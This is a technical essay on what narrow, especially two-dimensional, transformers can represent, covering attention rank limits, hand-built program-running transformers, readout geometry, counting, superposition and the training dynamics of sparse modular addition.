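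The theorem covers a string of n tokens whose embeddings, queries and keys all have d coordinates. If d ≥ n and the token vectors are linearly independent, W_Q and W_K can be chosen to produce any table of positive attention weights that add up to one for each query. If d < n, there are token vectors and a table that no W_Q and W_K can produce from them. The paper's counterexample has d = 1 and two tokens with embeddings 1 and 0. The second token's query is always zero, so it attends to both tokens equally and can't split its attention 75 to 25.

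This counterexample depends on a zero vector, but rank gives a more general reason. To produce given weights exactly, the scores must equal the logarithms of those weights, up to a scale factor and a constant for each query, so the table of logarithms can have rank at most d_k + 1. If each of 100 queries must give 98% of its attention to its own key and split the other 2% equally among the remaining 99, the query-key space needs 99 dimensions. If the 2% can fall anywhere, two dimensions are enough, as on the circle. The other 97 dimensions would only serve to spread the 2% evenly, which hardly affects the output.

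The paper's experiments also suggest that language models don't need arbitrary attention weights. The language model BERT-large normally divides its 1,024 embedding coordinates among its heads, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Going from 8 heads of width 128 to 32 heads of width 32 lowered its F1 score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, from 90.89 to 90.45. Most of the pre-training used strings of 128 tokens, so the narrower heads were far below the theorem's threshold, but they did only slightly worse. In a different model with a fixed number of heads, widening each head from 32 to 256 raised the score from 88.53 to 90.33. But this also added parameters, from 130 million to 218 million, which may explain part of the gain.

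Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021), in *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, studied sparse patterns and allowed some error. They consider attention tables of size L × L with at most k non-zero entries in any row or column, and they require the non-zero entries in a row to be within a factor γ of one another. They then prove that one fixed pair of matrices W_Q and W_K can approximate every such table, given a suitable input for each, if d_k is even and

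d_k ≥ 32 ε₂⁻² k² max(ln γ − ln ε₁ + ε₂, 1)² (2 ln L + ln(L − 1) + ln 2)

Here "approximate" means that every entry that should be zero is less than ε₁ times any entry in its row that should be non-zero, and that the ratios between non-zero entries are correct to within a factor of e^ε₂. The theorem requires ε₁ < 1 and ε₂ < √2. It also holds with a causal mask. For fixed k, γ, ε₁ and ε₂, the required dimension grows only logarithmically with L.

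The limit on columns excludes patterns in which many positions attend to the same token. Likhosherstov and colleagues also fix the matrices and then look for token vectors, the reverse of the earlier theorem by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. In a trained model, neither the matrices nor the vectors can be chosen freely for each pattern, because the matrices are the same for every string and the vectors come from the embeddings and earlier layers.

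The formula is of little use at small widths. For a single target per query and a ratio of 100 to 1, it requires thousands of coordinates even for short strings. The theorem also assumes that d_k is at most 2L, so with these settings it first applies at about 8,000 tokens, with about 16,000 coordinates. Keys on a circle allow the same selection with two coordinates, but the product of the key and query lengths then has to grow with the square of the number of keys. In the larger space, the vectors can stay short. In the paper's construction, keys have length about 1 and queries about 6 for these settings, however long the string.

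A smaller example shows the same trade-off. Two properties with ten possible values each can identify 100 keys, with a separate circle of ten points for each property. A four-dimensional head can add the scores from the two circles. The closest wrong key matches on one property and is one step away on the other, so its score is as far below the correct key's as a neighbour's would be on a single circle of ten. With scores divided by √4 instead of √2, a 100-to-1 ratio needs a product of query and key lengths of about 96, compared with 3,300 when all 100 keys share one circle in the plane.

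### What more heads, layers and feed-forward networks can fix

Two separate two-dimensional heads can't replace the four-dimensional head in that example. One would average the values of the ten keys that match on one property, and the other would do the same for the other property. Each head applies its own softmax before the model adds their outputs, so neither head selects the one key that matches on both.

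*On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) shows that replacing one full-rank head can take many low-rank heads. The task is to output whichever of several d-dimensional points is nearest to a query point. A single head with d_k = d can do this to any desired accuracy. When d is large, achieving a relative squared error of ε with heads of rank r requires at least on the order of (d/r)^(1/ε) heads. For r = 2 and ε = 1/4, doubling d multiplies this minimum by 16. For a biased version of the task, getting the error below the order of 1/d⁴ requires a number of heads that grows exponentially with d − r.

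These results concern heads narrower than their inputs. In the even-number model, the embeddings are also two-dimensional, so the head already has full rank and the embeddings limit it.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also proved that a layer with wider heads can be strictly more expressive than a standard layer with the same number of heads. A standard layer divides its width d among h heads, while their alternative gives each head d_p > d/h coordinates. The alternative layer can compute some functions that no standard layer can match on every input. The proof uses a layer whose heads all have the same score matrix, of rank d_p, and whose combined value and output matrices have full rank.

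More heads help when the model needs several separate lookups. With four keys on a circle, one head can attend to the north key while another attends to the south key. Heads can also combine to recover the value of a key that none of them could select alone. With three keys on a line, one head can attend to all three equally while two others each attend to one end. Three times the first head's output minus the other two outputs gives the middle key's value. This works only if the multiplier equals the number of keys.

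With more layers, a lookup can depend on the result of an earlier one. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) uses this in a hand-built transformer that simulates a computer with addressable memory. One attention layer matches an address, and the next retrieves the value stored there. If the program has to look up the address first, two more attention layers are enough. A later layer could also solve the two-property problem if earlier layers combine both properties into one suitably placed key.

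A feed-forward network can move keys out of the interior of the hull. If a model stores a token's index as a position along a line, a linear map keeps the points on a line, so only the two end points can get the highest attention score. A feed-forward network can bend the line into a curve on which every point is a corner of the hull. But it has to come before the attention step that uses the keys. In a one-layer model it comes after attention, so it can't help with selection. The embedding table can partly do the same thing because training can place each token anywhere in the plane.

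None of these additions removes the precision limit for a single two-dimensional head. A feed-forward network can lengthen the vectors, but the gap in attention scores between n keys of a given length still shrinks as 1/n².

### A computer made of two-dimensional heads

In *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos (2026) describes a transformer that he and colleagues at the AI company Percepta built to run computer programs. Its embeddings have 36 coordinates, which each of its seven layers splits among 18 attention heads, two per head. The model contains an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language to which other software can compile C programs. To add 3 and 5, for example, the model writes out a record of putting both numbers on a stack and then replacing them with 8.

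To read from memory, the model needs to find the entry with a given index. It stores index j at the key (2j, −j²) and looks up index i with the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is highest when j = i. This is the construction from earlier in the section for selecting one token. If the model looks up index 7, that entry scores 49, and entries 6 and 8 both score 48. (The post prints the second coordinate as j² without the minus sign. With that key, index 8 would score 176 and index 7 only 147, so the lookup would fail.)

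A lead of one point is too small for ordinary attention. After division by √2 and the softmax, index 7 would get only about twice the weight of each neighbour, and the queries would need to be about 6.5 times as long to make the ratio 100 to 1. Tzamos avoids this by using hard-max attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring key and averages the values if several keys tie. Two values stored at the same index have the same key, so they would be averaged. To return the more recent one, as the design requires, the model needs an added preference for later entries, such as the position term in the even-number model.

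Hard-max attention still needs numerical precision, because the keys get longer as the index increases while the winning key's lead stays at one point. The standard 32-bit format stores every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, which is 4,096 squared, so rounding could cause errors beyond index 4,096 unless the program used more digits or a different arrangement of keys.

The model can also keep running totals. If all keys are identical, attention averages the values, and multiplying by the number of entries gives their sum. In the addition example, the stack grows by one twice and then shrinks by one. The average change is 1/3, and multiplying by three gives the stack depth of 1. This calculation doesn't need two dimensions, since every key is the same.

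Percepta chose two dimensions for speed. Ordinary attention compares each new query with every earlier key. With hard-max attention in the plane, only the corners of the keys' convex hull matter, and they are in order around its edge. A search can repeatedly discard about half of them, so it finds the highest-scoring key among a million corners in about 20 search steps. Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, runs of millions of execution steps, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. The stored history still grows with every execution step, but *Loom*, another project that runs programs in a transformer, keeps the program and its memory in a table of fixed size.

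The weights were constructed rather than trained. The post refers at one point to the model having learned an interpreter, but it also describes software that generates the weights, and Percepta's public code, transformer-vm, compiles programs directly into transformer weights. The model is therefore strong evidence that two-dimensional heads can represent complicated computations, but much weaker evidence that training would find them. Tzamos writes that such heads are "flexible enough to train efficiently", but gives no training results and leaves open how capable large models of this kind would be.

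Someone could not understand the whole model from a few plots, because it has 126 heads, each with its own query-key plane, and 36-coordinate vectors connect them. People can explain how it works because they designed it.

### Trained models with narrow queries and keys

Trained models with narrow heads have done badly on tasks that need many properties to match at once. In the nearest-neighbour experiments in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, full-rank models learned the task easily and arrived at the paper's construction, while low-rank models struggled despite having several layers and feed-forward networks. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) reports a similar failure on in-context regression, where the prompt gives examples of an unknown function and the model has to predict its value for a new input. Transformers of several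 sizes couldn't solve this task unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

Narrow keys usually have a milder effect in language models. *More Value per Key* (2026) compares two ways of storing the same amount of key data in a model based on the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2. Validation accuracy was 42.7% with one set of 64-coordinate keys and 41.7% with two sets of 32-coordinate keys. Both versions used eight sets of 64-coordinate values.

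One can also train a model at full width and shrink its queries and keys afterwards. *DimPO* (2026) does this with learned linear projections and leaves the values unchanged. The projections are trained to preserve which keys each query prefers and how much attention the top keys receive. The paper investigates whether this works better than matching the full set of attention weights. The earlier 98% example suggests it might, since matching the last 2% can take up almost all the dimensions.

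Position encodings can complicate this kind of compression. Many language models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. *RACE* (2026), which also compresses the values, notes that a projection can be merged into the weight matrices only if it comes before this rotation. But the attention scores depend on the rotated queries and keys, so a projection that preserves the unrotated vectors well may still change what the model attends to.

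Narrow heads can also impair retrieval while barely changing average loss. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) trained language models with its own form of attention and head dimensions of 8, 16, 32 and 64. At 309 million parameters, their validation losses differed by only 0.02 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms). But when the models had to retrieve one item from a long text, accuracy was 14–17% with 8 dimensions, 42–47% with 16, 67–73% with 32 and 54–57% with 64. Even the narrowest of these heads had four times as many dimensions as a two-dimensional head.

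## How many tokens a plane can store and read out

The embedding is a lookup table, so training can give each token its own point in the plane, however many tokens there are. Recovering a token from its point is harder, because the readout is a linear map with only three learned numbers per token.

### Decision regions

At a final point h, token t gets the score w_t · h + b_t. The readout vector w_t is the token's row of the matrix W, and b_t is its bias. Token t outscores token s wherever

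(w_t − w_s) · h + b_t − b_s > 0

which is one side of a straight line. The decision region of t is the overlap of these half-planes, one for each rival token. It is therefore convex, with no holes, dents or separate pieces. If two distant points both have to produce an 8, every point on the line between them produces an 8 too.

This applies to the points that enter the readout. Mahajne and Moldwin drew their recall model's regions one step earlier, before the feed-forward network, which can bend the boundaries.

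Completing the square shows how the regions are laid out:

w_t · h + b_t = ½|h|² − ½(|h − w_t|² − r_t),  with r_t = |w_t|² + 2b_t

The first term is the same for every token, so the top-scoring token is the one that minimizes |h − w_t|² − r_t. If all the r_t are equal, this is the token whose readout vector is nearest to h, and the map is a Voronoi diagram. If they differ, the map is a weighted Voronoi diagram, whose boundaries are still straight but lie further from tokens with a larger r_t. Raising a token's bias enlarges its region, and lowering it can make the region vanish.

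### Tokens that can never win

Without biases, each region is a wedge with its tip at the origin, so lengthening h changes the model's confidence but not which token it ranks first. Readout vectors then behave like the keys in the previous section, and a token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others never gets the highest logit.

*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) calls such tokens unargmaxable and credits the hull result to Demeter and colleagues (2020). A translation model that always outputs its top-scoring token could never produce one. Demeter and colleagues found that the effect began to fade as the width rose to 200. The effect is much stronger in a plane. If 100 readout vectors were drawn at random from a normal distribution, about nine on average would be corners of the hull, and the tokens for the other 91 or so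 could never score highest.

Biases remove the problem. Suppose four tokens have readout vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a fifth has (0, 0). Without biases, the fifth always scores 0 and at least one of the others scores 0 or more, so the fifth can never win outright. If the fifth token alone has a bias of 0.5, it wins everywhere inside a square of side 1 centered on the origin. In general, setting every bias to −½|w_t|² makes all the r_t zero, so each token wins at its own readout vector, provided no two tokens share a readout vector.

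Unlike a token at a corner, a token inside the hull has a bounded region, so the model can't become more confident in it by moving h further out. The model has to enlarge the readout weights instead.

### One coordinate for any number of digits

The simplest case puts the digits on a line. If the final point has a coordinate x, give digit v the score

2vx − v² = x² − (x − v)²

With a readout weight of 2v and a bias of −v², digit v gets the logit 2vx − v², which is highest for the digit nearest to x. Percepta's memory lookup uses the same formula to select the matching index. If the second coordinate of h is always 1, its weight can serve as the bias, and the readout vectors (2v, −v²) then lie on a parabola. This parabolic readout can distinguish any number of digits, and hand-built models for ten-digit addition use it.

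When x equals v exactly, v leads its two neighbours by 1 and digits k steps away by k². If x is off by δ, the lead over the nearer neighbour falls to 1 − 2δ, reaching zero halfway between the digits. A lead of 1 gives v a probability of only about 56%. Multiplying every score by a scale s increases the lead, and the scale that the model needs depends on how accurate x is:

| Error in x | Lead before scaling | Scale for 99% probability |
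|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 23 |

The required scale hardly changes with the number of digits, but the weights and biases grow. At a scale of 5.3, the digit 9 needs a weight of about 95 and a bias of about −430. Centring the digits on zero halves the largest weight and quarters the largest bias. For a thousand numbers, the largest bias would be in the millions without centring.

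A plane offers better arrangements than a line. The next table compares three arrangements. In each, the correct token is 100 times as likely as its nearest neighbour when h is in the ideal place. Each entry is the required product of the longest readout vector's length and the furthest h's distance from the origin.

| Tokens | Circle, no biases | Line, with biases | Square grid, with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
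| 16 | 61 | 520 | 41 |
| 100 | 2,300 | 23,000 | 370 |
| 10,000 | 23 million | 230 million | 45,000 |

The product grows with the square of the number of tokens on the circle and the line, but only roughly in proportion to that number on the grid, because the grid's tokens fill the area of the plane. With readout vectors and final points up to about 212 long, a plane could store 10,000 tokens and read out each one with confidence, though training might not find such a grid.

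### Naming a token and matching a distribution

Ranking the correct token first is enough for recall or arithmetic. But in language modelling, several next words are usually possible, and the model has to give each the right probability.

Suppose four words have readout vectors pointing north, east, south and west, all of the same length. Opposite vectors cancel, so for every h

log p_N + log p_S − log p_E − log p_W

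has the same value, which depends only on the biases. Now suppose that half of all contexts are followed by N or S with equal probability, and the other half by E or W. A perfect model would have an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With these readout vectors, the best possible loss is ln 4, or 1.39, the same as guessing among all four words. The model can still make any one of them its top prediction.

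Swapping two words would fix these two contexts by letting N and S be neighbours. But any four points in a plane obey some fixed relation of this kind, so other pairs of words would then conflict. A vocabulary of V tokens has V − 3 independent relations that hold in every context. The model can therefore adjust only two numbers per context, while an arbitrary distribution over 50,000 tokens has 49,999.

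*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described this limit for language models in general. Let A be the table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. As *Sigsoftmax* (2018) states the theorem, if

d < rank(A) − 1

then the model gets the distribution wrong in at least one context. A readout bias acts like one more coordinate, fixed at 1, so a two-dimensional model with biases can match A exactly only if its rank is at most 4. In real language, the rank can be extremely high.

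The theorem holds whatever function computes h, so adding layers, attention heads or hidden units doesn't help while the last vector has two coordinates. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for the error, and in a wide model the error might be too small to matter. The four-word example suggests that it would be severe in a plane. A two-dimensional model could learn how common each word is and shift probability between a few broad groups, but I doubt it would be a useful language model.

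The recall task avoids the bottleneck because it needs only one spread-out distribution, the one that follows a number. After +, the answer is a single even number. At h = 0, the biases alone can produce the spread-out distribution. Moving h far enough in one of six directions brings the probability of one even number as close to 1 as desired.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* replaces the single softmax with a weighted average of several softmax distributions. In the four-word example, one distribution could favour N and another S, and their average would give each about half. This mixture model improved on the best results at the time on standard language benchmarks by a large margin, which its designers took as support for their theory. A two-dimensional model could also use a mixture, but it would then have several final points to plot per position.

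### Counting with too few dimensions

So far, each point has had to stand for one token. Counting is harder because a single vector may have to record how often each of many tokens occurs.

In theory, even one coordinate can store the count of every token. For strings of ten tokens, each distinct token can have its own power of 11 as its value (1, 11, 121 and so on). The base-11 digits of the string's sum are then the counts. But a standard 32-bit floating-point number, which is exact for whole numbers up to about 16.8 million, can hold the counts of only six distinct tokens this way, and the feed-forward network would still have to separate the digits.

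In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied the histogram task, in which a model counts how many times each token in a string occurs. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. In the main experiments, the models had one layer and the strings had ten tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32. The researchers varied the embedding dimension and the number of hidden units from 1 to 128 and trained five models for each combination.

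A small transformer can count tokens in two ways. In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with the others and encodes the number of matches as a length along one direction, which a single hidden unit can read. In inventory-based counting, the feed-forward network has a hidden unit for each token in the alphabet, and the unit for the current token reads its count.

Ordinary softmax attention can't do the first kind alone. Its weights add up to one, so anything all the tokens share comes out the same whatever the counts are. Adding an extra token at the start of the string solves this. The more often the current token occurs, the less attention the start token gets, so the start token's share indicates the count.

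With 32 dimensions, each token can have a direction at right angles to all the others. With fewer dimensions, tokens interfere, but some interference does no harm because the answer is a whole number. Behrens and colleagues worked out how much interference each design can tolerate and how many dimensions that would take. "Units" in the table means hidden units.

| Design, for 32 tokens and strings of ten | Dimensions |
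|---|---|
| Fixed averaging, one unit per token | 29 |
| Token comparison without softmax, one unit | 30 |
| Token comparison without softmax, one unit per token | 8 |
| Softmax with a start token, binary codes, one unit | 8 |
| Softmax with a start token, tokens on a quarter circle, one unit | 4 |

The paper gives 7 for both designs listed with 8, but its formulas give 8. The first three figures assume the embeddings keep interference as low as theory allows. The researchers couldn't find such embeddings for 29 or 30 dimensions, and their best explicit construction for the third design used 12 dimensions.

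Softmax helps because, if the scores are large enough, it gives almost no weight to a token that is merely similar to the current one. In the fourth design, each token's embedding contains the token's number in binary. This takes six coordinates for 32 tokens, and two more coordinates are used for the count.

The four-dimensional design puts the tokens on a quarter circle and can in principle handle any number of them, but with the same loss of precision as keys on a circle. For 33 tokens, the closest two have a dot product of 0.99954, compared with 1 for a token with itself. The model has to multiply the scores by almost 4,800 to keep nine near-matches from adding up to a false extra count. Behrens and colleagues built a working version by hand, but none of their training runs produced one. They suggest that the extreme precision makes it hard to learn.

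The narrowest models that learned the task had about as many dimensions as the binary design requires. Results in that range varied a lot between random starts. Learned embeddings did better than fixed random ones, so the models were adapting the geometry to the task. Accuracy was much worse on strings of 30 tokens with the same amount of training.

### How the cost grows with the vocabulary

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies how transformers can count the occurrences of a string's last token in that string. If the embedding dimension d is at least the vocabulary size m, uniform attention can build a histogram with one coordinate per vocabulary token, and a feed-forward network of width d can read out the right count. When m is at least 2d, this method's error on some strings of length n is at least of order √n.

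The second method needs only slightly more than log m dimensions. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so if there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c. A marker on the last position lets the model read that weight, and the feed-forward network must then convert 1/c to c. The values 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only about 0.0001, and the paper proves that a network with one layer of ReLU units needs a width proportional to n to separate all the counts.

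A further theorem covers models with any number of layers. Crowded embeddings force some two tokens close together. Take a string of N copies of one of them, followed by one more copy, and then replace the first N tokens with the other. The input vectors hardly change, but the correct count falls by N, so the network has to amplify a tiny difference. Yehudai and colleagues show that the error is at least

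N/2 − (H K₁ K₂)^L R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

for some such string. H is the number of heads, L the number of layers and R the greatest length of an embedding. K₁ limits how much the value matrices can stretch a vector, and K₂ does the same for the feed-forward networks.

With N = 100 and m = 10,000, a two-dimensional model can avoid errors only if (H K₁ K₂)^L R is at least 4,950. With 14 dimensions, the bound drops to about 47. The theorem therefore allows a two-dimensional model to count, but only with very large weights.

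Finding the count of the most common token is harder still. For a one-layer model with h heads that stores numbers with p bits, the product dhp has to grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n. The proof splits the string in half and considers the problem of deciding whether any token appears in both halves. All information about the first half has to pass through the attention output, which has about dhp bits, or 64 for one two-dimensional head with 32-bit numbers.

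The researchers also trained models with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions on vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. Error rose with vocabulary size, and once the vocabulary was large enough relative to d, the models did no better than guessing the average count. Wider models and models with more layers and heads could handle larger vocabularies before this happened. The paper's abstract describes a strict drop in performance at the threshold d = m, but its discussion of the results describes a steady decline. The histogram models also learned to count 32 tokens with far fewer than 32 dimensions, though only in short strings. So d = m looks more like the point where the easy method stops working than a limit on what models can learn.

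The paper's tests on pretrained language models provide less evidence about width. They used vocabularies of two, four or eight different numbers, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to have caused the errors.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers can test any combination of polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the number of c's, even without position vectors or a causal mask. The result shows that a suitable transformer exists for each test, but not how wide it has to be for a given vocabulary.

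### When features share directions

Counting shows what interference costs. In the 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues ask when a model does better by accepting that cost. Their network compresses a list of features x into h = Wx and tries to recover it as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature i has a direction W_i and an importance I_i. When only feature i is active, at full strength, the loss is

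I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

The first term rewards the network for storing the feature, and the second penalises false readings on the other features. Storing more features than dimensions is worthwhile only because ReLU removes the negative readings. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive readings.

Features that point in opposite directions interfere only when both are active. If one has strength 0.8 and its opposite has strength 0.5, h records only the difference, so the network outputs 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second. If the features are active independently, both are active on 4% of inputs when each is active 20% of the time, and on 64% when each is active 80% of the time.

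Which features occur together also affects their directions. In two dimensions, the networks put features that never occurred together opposite each other, and put features that always occurred together at right angles. With three such pairs, there was no room for right angles, so the networks put the members of each pair side by side, forming a hexagon. When features were more common, the pairs began to merge, each into a single direction for the average of its two members. When features were active at least half the time, the result resembled principal component analysis.

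Features also compete for space. In a pentagon of five equally common features, making one more common pushed the others away from it. Making one about 2.5 times rarer than the rest collapsed the pentagon into two opposite pairs, and the rare feature was dropped. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks with 1,000 features. More frequent features tended to be better represented, and most features were stored either almost fully or hardly at all. Changing the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, changed the amount of superposition.

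Elhage and colleagues found two-dimensional networks much harder to train than three-dimensional ones, so they had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

### A clearer picture with less readable coordinates

The same paper measures how much of a dimension feature i has by dividing |W_i|² by the sum of the squared projections of all features, including feature i, onto the direction of W_i. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, each feature in an opposite pair scores ½, and each feature in the pentagon scores ⅖. Twelve tokens spaced evenly around a circle would each score ⅙.

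The more features a plane holds, the less a single coordinate reveals about which one is active. If one corner of the pentagon is on the horizontal axis, a horizontal reading of 0.31 could mean that either neighbouring feature is active, or that the corner's own feature is weakly active. The vertical coordinate distinguishes these cases, so the plot is easy to read even though neither axis means anything alone. With five dimensions, each feature could have its own axis, but a single plot could not show all five directly.

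Hidden units are limited in the same way. A unit that reads from a plane is active on one side of a line, so it can single out a token only if that token is at a corner of the convex hull of all the tokens. With one dimension per token, each token can have its own unit, as in inventory-based counting. Narrowing the embeddings to make them easier to plot can therefore make individual units harder to label.

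The parabolic readout is an exception, since its single coordinate, x, stores many digits and still has an obvious meaning. But that meaning is misleading when attention blends digits. If attention puts half its weight on a 3 and half on a 5, x is 4, and the readout returns 4, which may not be in the string.

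## How training finds a solution in the plane: sparse modular addition

Several of the two-dimensional solutions described so far have weights that were chosen by hand. In *A Visual Case Study of the Training Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024) instead trained a small transformer with two-dimensional embeddings, plotted its vectors throughout training and turned the plots into videos.

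The task is sparse modular addition. The input is a string of 12 tokens, each a number from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the sum of the first five modulo p. The other seven tokens are irrelevant, but the model has to learn this from examples. With p = 2, the answer is 1 if the first five tokens contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For example, any string that starts 1 0 1 1 0 has the answer 1.

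### One query and a circle of embeddings

The model makes one prediction per string. It adds a token vector E(x_t) to a position vector P(t), as the recall model does, but then scales the result to length 1:

z_t = (E(x_t) + P(t)) / |E(x_t) + P(t)|

RMS normalisation, a simpler version of layer normalisation, keeps each vector's direction, so the embeddings all lie on a circle. Layer normalisation would collapse the plane to two points. With p = 2, there are 24 embeddings, one for each combination of token and position.

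Attention uses a single learned query q, which is the same for every string, and has no key matrix. A value matrix V transforms the embeddings, and the attention weights combine them into one point:

ξ = Σ_t a_t V z_t,  where the weights a_t are the softmax of the scores q · z_t / √2

Odonnat and colleagues call ξ the sequence embedding. The feed-forward network then produces

ζ = ξ + Σ_i u_i σ(w_i · ξ/|ξ| + b_i)

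where σ is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The score of each possible answer y is E(y) · ζ, so the token vectors also serve as the readout. With p = 2, the model has 34 learned numbers outside the feed-forward network and five more for each hidden unit.

The hidden units receive ξ/|ξ|, so they depend only on the direction of the sequence embedding ξ. If two sequence embeddings lie on the same ray from the origin, the feed-forward network produces the same output for both, and only the residual connection preserves the difference between them.

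### The ideal circuit

The answer doesn't change if someone reorders the first five tokens or replaces the last seven. An ideal model would build both facts into its attention step. It would give the first five positions the same position vector, so that order makes no difference, and point the query towards those embeddings and away from the rest. The sequence embedding would then depend only on how many times each number occurs among the first five tokens. The number of possible combinations for k relevant tokens is

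(k + p − 1)! / (k! (p − 1)!)

which is 6 for p = 2 and 21 for p = 3. A revised version of the paper calls an attention circuit of this kind a clustering head, because it sends all inputs that are equivalent for the task to the same point.

Here is an example for p = 2 with invented weights. Let E(0) = (1, 0) and E(1) = (−1, 0). The five relevant positions have the vector (0, 1.73), and the seven irrelevant ones have (0, −20). After normalisation, a relevant 0 is at (0.5, 0.87) and a relevant 1 is at (−0.5, 0.87). The irrelevant tokens are all close to (0, −1), because their position vector is much longer than their token vector. With the query (0, 4), the irrelevant tokens together receive less than 1% of the attention, and the relevant tokens share the rest equally. If V leaves vectors unchanged, the six clusters lie in a row at a height of about 0.87.

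| 1s among the first five | Possible arrangements | Horizontal coordinate | Direction | Correct answer | Answer without the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 60° | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 71° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 83° | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.1 | 97° | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | −0.3 | 109° | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.5 | 120° | 1 | 1 |

The readout predicts 0 on the right side of the plane and 1 on the left, which is already correct for 22 of the 32 arrangements (69%). The feed-forward network only has to move the second cluster to the left and the fifth to the right. Two ReLU units can produce a push that is strong at 71° and zero at the other five directions, and two more can do the same at 109°. Four hidden units are therefore enough to get every answer right, and multiplying V and the output weights by a large number makes the predictions confident.

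With p = 3, the 21 clusters fill a triangle whose corners are the values of 0, 1 and 2. The attention can't give all three numbers the same score, because embeddings with equal scores lie on a line at right angles to the query, and a line crosses the circle at no more than two points. The clusters stay separate but are unevenly spaced. Changing any one of the five tokens changes the answer, so neighbouring clusters never have the same label, and the feed-forward network has to separate them all.

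### What training produces instead

The trained models rarely match this design exactly. Odonnat and colleagues give examples of three kinds of departure but do not count how often each occurs.

In many models, attention leaks onto irrelevant positions, and the value matrix V compensates. For example, if a model attends to position 7 but V sends a 0 and a 1 there to almost the same point, the token at that position hardly affects the sequence embedding. Someone looking only at the attention weights would wrongly conclude that the model uses position 7, but a plot of the values would correct the mistake. V is the same for every position and can bring two points together only by flattening the plane along the line between them. It therefore can't correct leaks at several positions if the lines between the points for 0 and 1 run in very different directions. Flattening the plane completely along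 one direction would put all the sequence embeddings on one line through the origin, where the hidden units could distinguish only two directions.

Other models concentrate their attention on the relevant tokens that aren't 0. The paper says that the sequence embedding can still record the sum, which is possible only if the 0s or the irrelevant tokens get some attention. Attention weights add up to one, so if only the 1s got attention, the output would be the value of a 1 whether the string had one of them or five. If each 0 gets a tenth of the weight of a 1, the share going to 1s is 71%, 87%, 94%, 98% and 100% for one to five of them. The clusters still exist, but those for the higher counts are so close together that a reader could easily mistake several of them for one.

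A second departure is that a model learns only some of the invariances. In one example, the sequence embedding changed with the irrelevant token at position 6, and also when the token at position 1 or 5 swapped places with another relevant token. Such a model could have up to 32 clusters instead of six, because there are four possible counts for positions 2 to 4 and two possible tokens at each of positions 1, 5 and 6. The feed-forward network can still label every cluster correctly, but it would partly be working from a list of cases. Saying that the model counts the 1s among the first five tokens would then describe its answers correctly but misdescribe how it gets them.

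Odonnat and colleagues call the remaining models fuzzy. Their sequence embeddings form groups that follow no familiar pattern, yet the models answer correctly on strings they haven't seen. These models are the clearest evidence so far that a person can plot every vector in a model and still have no short explanation of why it works.

### Two drops in the loss

The loss typically stays flat for a while and then falls twice. During the flat stretch, the weights wander and the sequence embeddings have no clear structure. In the first drop, all the weights change quickly and the sequence embeddings form clusters, which stay roughly in place for the rest of training. The second drop comes soon afterwards, or sometimes at the same time, as the feed-forward network learns to label the clusters. Its weights change at a steady pace throughout, although the decision regions change a lot.

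Odonnat and colleagues compare the flat stretch to being stuck near a saddle point, where the loss is almost level in every direction although some directions eventually lead down. Their measurements fit this account, since the gradients of every layer peak when the loss drops. The task may explain why such a point exists. Knowing four of the five relevant tokens gives predictions no better than chance, because the fifth could make the sum odd or even. A model therefore gains almost nothing from attending to some of the right positions until it takes account of them all.

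The recall model's loss also fell before its errors did, but its early gains came from learning token frequencies. In modular addition, all answers are about equally common, so frequencies don't help. On other tasks, partial solutions lower the loss, and training goes through more stages. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict tokens that depend on several groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. The models learned one group at a time, starting with the most important. All the attention heads attended to the same group at first and specialised only later, which a model with one head can't do.

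The appendix to the revised paper reports the same connection between loss drops and gradients in models with 3 and 64 dimensions. But the three-dimensional run it plots stays below 60% accuracy, so that run shows little about how a model finds a solution.

The revised paper also gives a mathematical argument that gradient descent can learn clustering heads. It derives the gradient of the loss with the embeddings held fixed, and states that the gradient is zero for models with a clustering head. But every term in the gradient contains the difference between the predicted and true probabilities, so the gradient vanishes for any model that is always right and fully confident, whether or not it has a clustering head. A zero gradient also means only that training would stay at those weights if it reached them, not that it would reach them, and the researchers say that they don't distinguish minima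 from saddle points. The better evidence is that clustering heads appeared in the trained models. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, a later paper on the same task, reports this too.

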